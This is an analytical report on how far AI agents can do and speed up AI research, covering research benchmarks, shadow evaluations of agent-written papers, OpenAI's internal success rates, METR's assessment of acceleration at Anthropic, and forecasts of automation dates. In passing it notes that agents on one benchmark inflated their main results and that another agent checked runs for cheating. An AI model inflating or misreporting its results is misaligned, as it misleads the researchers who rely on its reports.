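The problems came from prominent 2025 conference papers on subjects such as reinforcement learning and continual learning. Each problem kept the paper's data, scoring programs and older methods, but left out its new method. Putting that method back closely reproduced the published scores, which showed that the setup worked. The agent had 12 to 24 hours on one GPU, and $10 to $20 to spend on model use, to find its own method. The papers were chosen because they had probably appeared after the models' training data ended, and another agent checked for cheating.

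The agent beat the older methods in only one of the 15 runs, on a problem about explaining predictions from time series, where it also beat the human solution. On average, it produced valid results for 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks, most of which involved applying a method to another dataset or setting. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. All these models are now old, so the large difference between the best run and the typical run is more informative about current systems than the success rate.

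An unreliable agent can still be useful if a company can identify its successes. With a 1-in-15 chance of success per attempt, an agent would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 independent attempts. A program could pick out a success if it could score the attempts reliably. Otherwise, someone might have to read 45 papers, most of them wrong.

### Answering an open question

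Some AI-written papers have already passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention one that the ACL conference accepted in 2025, after people had helped prepare the manuscript. But peer review is very inconsistent. When the NeurIPS machine-learning conference had two committees assess the same papers, it found that a rerun of the review process would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that are accepted.

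Kirgis and colleagues therefore developed *shadow evaluations*. They give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors review the agent's work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a model for tables normally handles. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credits and full web access.

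The agent did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

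Both papers were rejected anyway, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, found the experiments bizarre and the choices behind them hard to justify. The agent had picked the personality traits by hand and used a small training set without explaining why. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had concluded there was no useful signal inside the model after trying a few and failing. He also saw little that went beyond earlier work. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow.

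The agent started with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had tried, but gave up on them too quickly. It planned 42 hours of exploration for the persona question but settled on an approach after five hours. For the question about data, it tested and rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then did not change direction in the 110 hours left before the original deadline. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

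The agent also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This copy never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the authors later raised. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims rather than redesigning the experiments, and it treated a fatal flaw much like a minor one.

To check whether the agent software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about data with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. Sol found a better dataset, but it again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

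Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents didn't inflate their main results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because they had no single number to beat, but the tasks and instructions also differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether that was the reason.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The core team is also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It discloses this, along with disagreements among the collaborators. These are good reasons to be cautious about the interpretation, but they don't explain away the weak experiments that both the human and AI reviewers noticed.

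### Daily work at AI companies

Companies measure how often their own models succeed at research tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported how often agents completed tasks without human intervention. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

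The rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report, as cited in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are particular tasks, so they overlap.

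| Work at OpenAI | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (category) | 69% |
| Analysis (category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (category) | 43% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

These are OpenAI's own estimates for its models, and they apply only to the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Researchers may also avoid tasks that agents would obviously fail, in which case the rates overstate what agents could do across all research. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

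Higher reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. (What such task lengths imply for the usual time-horizon trends belongs with the forecasts.)

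According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46% because it is a share of all Anthropic's research, including supervised work, while OpenAI's is the share of delegated tasks of a certain length that agents complete alone. An agent could succeed at half of all two-to-four-hour tasks while leading much less than half of the research. Naam also complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, which makes the 26% harder to assess.

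### What researchers would give up for agents

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute.

The answers give a rough idea of how much the agents are worth. If six people with agents are as productive as ten without them, agents make each person 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as productive. Suppose output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, where *a* is labour's weight. If losing 30% of the compute exactly cancels the benefit of the agents, then

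1.67^a × 0.7^(1 − a) = 1

This gives a weight of about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute. The compute weight is at the low end of Ho and Whitfill's range for compute's share of research spending. The calculation also implies that agents make a team's research about 23% faster. But these figures rest on opinions about a trade nobody has made, and the two medians may come from people with very different teams. The calculation ignores any chips that the team would free by giving up its agents.

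Judging the agents by their working time would give a much higher estimate of their value than the survey's, which is about two-thirds of an extra colleague. According to iXBT, they now run for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day in October.

OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of them. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. These accounts are weak evidence on the exact division of credit because it is hard to identify which ideas mattered. But like the shadow evaluations, they indicate that agents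 are better at carrying out ideas than at choosing them.

### Why cheap checking helps

Agents tend to do better when they can easily check a result than when someone has to judge whether it matters. With a quick and reliable score, an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that work, even if it has little idea why. Developers can also use such scores in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted and where programs can easily check the answers.

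Cheap checking also makes it more worthwhile to delegate. Suppose a task takes a researcher *T* hours, an agent completes it with probability *p*, and checking the result takes *c* hours. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task herself. Delegating then takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours of her time on average, so it saves time only if

*c* < *pT*

For an agent to save a researcher time on a three-hour task, checking its work must take less than 83 minutes if it succeeds 46% of the time, or less than 45 minutes if it succeeds 25% of the time. Checking a speedup may take one training run. But to check whether a negative result is convincing, a researcher may have to work through the data, the experiments and the earlier literature, which could take more time than the agent saved.

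*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the shadow evaluations, also distinguishes between tasks with and without a clear measure of success. It predicts fast progress where success is easy to measure, such as in the efficiency of AI systems, but argues that this is unlikely to lead to broad self-improvement. Whether it does depends partly on the extent to which companies can turn frontier research into well-defined scores, which nobody has measured.

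### Results that don't fit

Agents did badly on InnovationEval and ResearchGym even though both had numerical scores. An agent can tell from a score that its method isn't good enough, but not what to try next. If small changes each bring a small gain, the agent can keep improving, but if success requires a different kind of method, it may never get close. InnovationEval's score was also noisy and took a lot of compute to measure.

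OpenAI's figures only partly fit the explanation. Engineers can test whether code for serving models works and how fast it runs, yet agents succeeded at only 25% of that work. They did much better at communication, which has no obvious automatic test. The serving code may have to work with large existing systems, while people may accept a message that is good enough. A task's difficulty and the standard it has to meet can therefore matter more than how easy it is to check.

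Discoveries outside AI companies show a similar mixture. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, some acceleration in mathematics and no dramatic change in optimisations. Many optimisations are easy to check, so one would expect more of them. METR counted only public discoveries, and companies may be keeping their optimisations private, or people may already have found most of the easy gains in some areas.

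Epoch found another exception in WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, where progress hadn't accelerated as it had elsewhere. This may be because companies hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on tasks of that form. Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. Still, the ease of checking a task may help AI progress much less if developers haven't trained models on similar tasks.

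Agents can also make some good judgments without a score, as their initial ideas in the shadow evaluations show. The AI reviewers recognised serious flaws and might eventually provide the missing check. But both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewers can recognise good research or just reject everything.

I would therefore treat cheap checking as a major advantage, but not as enough on its own.

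### Small samples and limited budgets

A fairly capable agent could still have two papers rejected. Before the shadow evaluations, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that the agent would produce a paper deserving at least a weak acceptance. An agent with a 30% chance on each question would fail both 49% of the time. The detailed reviews are better evidence of weak judgment than the number of rejections, because the same mistakes appeared in both papers and again with another model.

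ResearchGym's single success in 15 runs also leaves the true success rate uncertain. It could plausibly be from 0.2% to 32% if the runs were independent, but they probably weren't quite independent, because the agent tried each problem three times. InnovationEval has only one target method, SDPO, and an agent that can't find it might find something equally useful elsewhere.

The independent tests could be too pessimistic because companies can spend far more on agents. At OpenAI, the heaviest 10% of users each spend about $23,000 a day or more on agents at customer prices, over seven times an agent's budget for a whole project in the shadow evaluations. Companies can also run many attempts in parallel and build software to suit their own models. But Claude Opus 4.8 left most of its budget unspent, so more money wouldn't have helped without better judgment about how to use it.

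Small budgets can also make agents look better than they would be in frontier research. Like TasteVal, these independent tests didn't measure whether an agent can tell which ideas will still work at full scale.

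## Has AI already sped up AI research?

An agent that can't run a good research project by itself may still make the people around it much faster. Tests of agents can't show whether this has happened, so the evidence has to come from how quickly a company's models improve. In 2026, METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic's record. METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

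METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can partly check the doubling against test scores, but they can't check the 80% this way because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it before publication.

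In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's summary of the evidence it saw, which included scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, spending on agents, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so wishful reading of the data is less of a worry.

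### How the index measures acceleration

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. One benchmark can't track several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index therefore combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its standard form, the chance that a model passes an item is

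1 / (1 + e^(−d(c − b)))

where c is the model's capability, b is the item's difficulty and d is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty passes half the time. Fitting these numbers to all the known scores at once gives every model a place on the same scale, even if it took only some of the tests.

Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. The internal and public scores overlap very little, so a point on Anthropic's index isn't directly comparable with a point on Epoch's.

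To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts, puts the current trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

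Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out. Almost every version gave a figure of around two, so the result doesn't depend on one odd choice of method. But all the versions use the same short history of one company's models, so any other factor that affected most of the recent models would affect most of the versions too.

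Three of those models are unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7x in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku estimate because it includes newer internal models.

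### A steeper line or a single jump

Based on public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue that AI ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the rate of progress did not change lastingly. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, which had been Anthropic's largest. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a version of this argument against METR's estimate. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that after allowing for this jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

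A single jump could make the slope look steeper. At the old rate, scores would rise by 15 points in a year, and at 1.4 times that rate they would rise by 21. Adding a jump of 8 points brings the total to 29, which is what dprkay reads off METR's graph. The next year, scores would rise by only 21 points unless Anthropic again moved to a much larger model.

dprkay tried something similar, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models and allowing both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. This fitted the data quite well with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay accepts that METR has a good answer to the claim that there was *only* a jump.

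| Reading of Anthropic's record | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5x |
| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| METR, from index scores | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, from all its evidence | About 2x (1.3x to 3x) |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63x |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.4x |

The pace changed under all of these readings, but they differ on how much of the past year's gain will recur. That difference matters far more for forecasting than for describing the past year. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

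The baseline is another source of error. According to Infobae, METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 18 points a year, 29 points a year is a speed-up of 1.6x.

### Was Anthropic catching up?

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. According to Rodriguez, METR said this may be because Anthropic was catching up or because its models were less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

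In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* written after METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist defends the first possibility in detail. On Epoch's public index, the best score across all companies began to rise about twice as fast in the middle or second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't accelerate until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If coding agents had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the best score should now be rising about four times as fast as it did before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning a year later than OpenAI.

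Epoch AI's analysis of the earlier acceleration makes this more plausible. On three of its four metrics, a separate trend for reasoning models fit the data best, with a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast as for other models. A new training method can evidently speed up progress for a long time, even when agents are too weak to help much with the research.

This is a problem for METR's argument that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and hardly anyone credits it to coding agents. METR had Anthropic's internal history of reinforcement learning, which might show whether the company adopted the method late, but readers can't tell from the public report.

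On the other side, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the finding with public data. Rodriguez says Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on it and came away convinced. This is evidence that the acceleration happened, but weaker evidence for the claim about its cause, since nostalgebraist also finds the acceleration in public data.

### Why METR attributes most of it to AI

Anthropic uses much more training compute than it did a year ago, but it was also adding compute before October 2025. If each doubling of compute adds a fixed number of points to the index, steady exponential growth in compute produces a straight line. Compute could have made the line steeper only by growing faster than before. METR saw Anthropic's training-compute figures and is confident that faster compute growth wasn't the cause.

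The size of the change makes the conclusion easy to believe. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for the feedback loop was that doubling compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index. If Anthropic's points are worth about the same, an extra 14 points a year would take about three extra doublings a year, so growth in training compute would have had to rise from 4.5-fold a year to nearly 40-fold. Still, as Ord argues, a single large training run can produce a jump without any change in the long-run growth of compute.

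With training compute excluded, METR looked at what else could have kept the pace high. Many of Anthropic's researchers said AI had sped up their area a lot. One told METR that promising directions had come from people who "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The timing also fits an AI speedup, because the line steepens around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Most of the benefit still comes from AI assisting people, but researchers reported early signs of autonomous contributions in several parts of training.

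The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the line bends. The 80% is AI's share of the speed-up in October 2026, and METR thinks AI's contribution had grown by then. Taken literally, it means that without AI, Anthropic's pace would now be about 1.2 times the old one instead of twice.

Faster growth in a company's *experimental* compute would speed up its software progress even if its training runs grew at the old rate and AI gave its researchers no help. METR's headline findings rule out an acceleration in training compute, but not in experimental compute. They list experimental compute among the possible bottlenecks for which METR saw no significant evidence over the next 12 months, which doesn't show whether the supply grew unusually fast last year.

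A fairly modest increase in experimental compute would matter here. Suppose that Anthropic had twice as much as its earlier trend would have given it, that compute has a weight of two-thirds in research, and that software had been providing half of all progress. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, software progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. That increase would be more than the 20% of the speed-up that METR leaves for all causes other than AI. Todd's figures in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* show that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, so it could probably have afforded the compute. An outsider would need to know whether it bought the chips and gave them to researchers.

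### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and could freely state its highest-level conclusions.

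The redacted parts include most of the argument for the 80% and the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check whether algorithmic efficiency inside Anthropic began to improve faster, which stage of training the gains came from, or how METR weighed them against hiring and data. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to fit it together. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

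Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to determine.

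His argument is reasonable, but the public must still rely on an assessor's judgement about a company that had final say over the evidence. Later arrangements may be better. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

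### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that figure. If people really work 12 times as fast, it seems odd that progress has only doubled.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both could be true. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. Her argument has three steps:

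1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If each used to provide half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable, and widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused.
2. If labour and experimental compute matter equally under the Cobb-Douglas formula, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in software, or about 4 to 9 times.
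3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, it takes still more labour to keep up the new pace, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

Cotra finds it surprising how well this matches the twelvefold self-report, while stressing that the true number could be much higher or lower. The match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the second step depends heavily on the production function. These are the increases in labour that would make software progress 2.5 or 3 times as fast with experimental compute on its old trend, before any allowance for harder ideas:

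| Assumption about labour and compute | 2.5x software progress | 3x software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (p = 0.5), equal weights | 4.7x | 6.1x |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 6.3x | 9x |
| Cobb-Douglas, compute weighted two-thirds | 16x | 27x |
| Complements (p = −0.5), equal weights | 14x | 42x |

Almost any self-report from 5x to 40x would match one of these rows. But if compute has a weight of two-thirds, multiplying labour by 12 multiplies software progress by only 2.3 and overall progress by about 1.6.

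The staff probably didn't mean the kind of uplift the formula requires. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to living in a time warp, in which a researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading, typing and everything else for each day outside. By Amdahl's law, a researcher who only writes code 12 times as fast gains far less. When OpenAI's staff were asked what they would give up to keep their agents, their answers implied that each person is about 1.67 times as productive. The companies and models differ, but the gap between 1.67 and 12 is large enough to suggest that the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

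METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain isn't the same as a company's. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

The best-known reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up is a 2025 experiment by METR. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes how 16 experienced developers worked on real tasks in software projects they knew well, with METR randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI for. AI made them take 19% longer. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The models in that trial are long obsolete, and new data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026)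 suggested that more recent models were probably speeding developers up. The trial still shows that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, as well as by how much.

Output records don't rely on people's own estimates, but they have other problems. Thomas Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day. He assumed that each line is as useful as before and applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In a simple case where coding has a weight of one-third in research and nothing else changes, eight times the code gives exactly twice the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the one about the usefulness of each line is particularly hard to believe if agents write longer programs than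 people do.

### Public optimisation records

If AI were making algorithmic research several times as fast, we might expect to see the speedup outside the companies too. In its August 2026 note, METR examined seven public records and found that optimisation hadn't clearly accelerated.

Five of the seven are weak evidence of what AI can do, because no language model contributed to the plotted records. They include the theoretical limit for multiplying large matrices, where humans proved every improvement, and a prize for compressing Wikipedia, where the leading entry hasn't changed since October 2023. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and only one change to its main code is credited to a language model.

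The two records with AI contributions are more relevant. In the NanoGPT speedrun, AI systems get credit for five improvements, a fairly small share of the total. In a similar contest to train an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the 2.59-second record by about 23%, which is a real achievement but not an outstanding one by the contest's historical standards.

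METR called the absence of an acceleration somewhat puzzling, given so much excitement about optimisation by AI. The NanoGPT record is more ambiguous than the summary suggests, because it barely changed from January to August 2025 but has improved regularly since September. Contestants who used AI without saying so may have accelerated progress. Such an acceleration would roughly coincide with the bend in Anthropic's line, though regular improvement after a period of little change is weak evidence of this.

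Companies have also announced gains that wouldn't appear in these records. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol improved another model's training, which made text generation over 15% more efficient. A company would need a great many gains like AlphaEvolve's to triple the pace of software progress.

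The August note and the November assessment are compatible because the note covers public contests through early August, while the assessment covers a company with more compute, unreleased models and good reasons to keep its discoveries secret. But the public records are evidence against the idea that current AI makes every kind of algorithmic research much faster wherever people use it.

### Well-specified tasks and daily work

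AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and companies can train their models on similar tasks. METR acknowledges that the index could therefore exaggerate the real improvement. The index could also miss some improvement. As Rodriguez reports, METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't sped up much, even while AI has been helping to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

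Naam thinks exaggeration is the larger problem. He argues that automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks over the messy work people do inside companies. He therefore prefers figures on how OpenAI and Google use agents in their own work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's benchmark trend predicted.

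Naam's objection uses hardly any Anthropic data, and it concerns what agents can finish alone, which can grow slowly even if AI assistance brings large benefits. OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks also rose considerably between March and October. Still, he identifies a real gap in the case for a feedback loop. The loop depends on models getting better at research, but METR measured how fast they get better at well-specified tasks. If a doubled pace on the index brings much less than a doubled pace in daily work, the next models will help researchers less than the index suggests.

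### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had decided in advance what would count as dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, the July 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the speedup must be plausibly attributable to AI that automates research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. By the time both conditions are met, Anthropic plans to be monitoring what happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

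In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR checked this with the company's private numbers and got 1.97. The uncertainty in any such estimate is far larger than the 0.03 difference between that figure and two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

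After METR's report, Cotra concluded that the threshold had already been crossed, although Anthropic said in its share-sale filing only that this "may imminently" happen. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic says in a later filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis within weeks, along with new security measures.

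The second condition requires Anthropic to show only that AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration, not that AI produced it. So Anthropic could be right that it has crossed the threshold even if nostalgebraist is right that most of the speed-up came from adopting reinforcement learning late.

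## What do forecasts of research automation extrapolate, and where can they go wrong?

METR measured what had already happened at one company. To turn such a measurement into a date for full automation, a forecaster has to pick a trend to extend and decide how far it must go before AI systems can do the research alone. The main methods do this differently:

| Method | What it starts from | What counts as automation | Newest forecast |
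|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Length of the tasks AI completes | AI completes projects of some chosen length | Months-long research projects by mid-2028 (2026) |
| Modelling research | Pace of progress, help with coding, research taste | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | 2027 (10 November 2026) |
| Company measures | Share of research that AI leads | The share approaches 100% | Late 2027 (November 2026) |
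| Expert surveys | Respondents' own judgement | Whatever the question specifies | Slower, steady or much faster progress all plausible to 2030 (February 2026) |

### Extending time horizons

From 2019 to 2025, the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, or about 3.3x a year. METR then revised its tasks for 2026, and *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, puts the growth at 10x a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

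Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time in early 2026, according to the METR chart that Naam reproduces. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the length of tasks AI can complete at that success rate would have to double 5.4 times to reach a month. That would happen around the start of 2028 if the length doubles every four months, or in 2029 if it doubles every seven. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite extrapolations, which they call tentative, in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

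It is much less clear how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can do research alone. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, originally used time horizons to forecast when AI would automate coding. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it's unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. Raising the requirement from a one-month project to a one-year project delays the forecast by 14 months if horizons grow at the faster pace and by 25 months if they grow at the slower one. People also disagree about whether horizon growth will keep accelerating as models improve, and this assumption can change the forecast date even more.

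The starting point is uncertain too. Naam converts index scores into time horizons that are 33 times as long as the tasks on which OpenAI's agents reach 80% success in the company's own work. For Google, the ratio is 41. Some of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert in the particular field may need as little as a tenth of that. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the gap between METR's tasks and randomly selected tasks inside AI companies is only two- or threefold, and he doesn't think it is growing rapidly.

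A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by only about 20 months if horizons doubled every four months. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, the benchmark's doubling time is too short to use for real research.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results on a new set of tasks, some much longer than before and some more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster therefore needs at least one curve for verifiable tasks and another for work that requires judgement, and METR has only just begun to collect data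 for the latter.

### Modelling coding and research taste

The AI Futures Project also tries to model how better AI systems speed up the research that improves them. In its current approach, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI systems first automate coding and then supply more of the research taste. The model uses *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, to set the point at which AI can do all the coding.

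In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead proposed a new way to find that point. They start from coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If uplift is 3 today and the remainder doubles every six months, the remainder would grow from 2 to 32 in two years, giving an uplift of 33. They extend the trend until the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

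Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published their newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. It focuses on a milestone they call Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now think AI will probably reach this milestone in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

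They calculate from METR's estimates that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They then use several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive:

| What Lifland and colleagues extend | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
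| Anthropic's levels of automation | Late 2027 |
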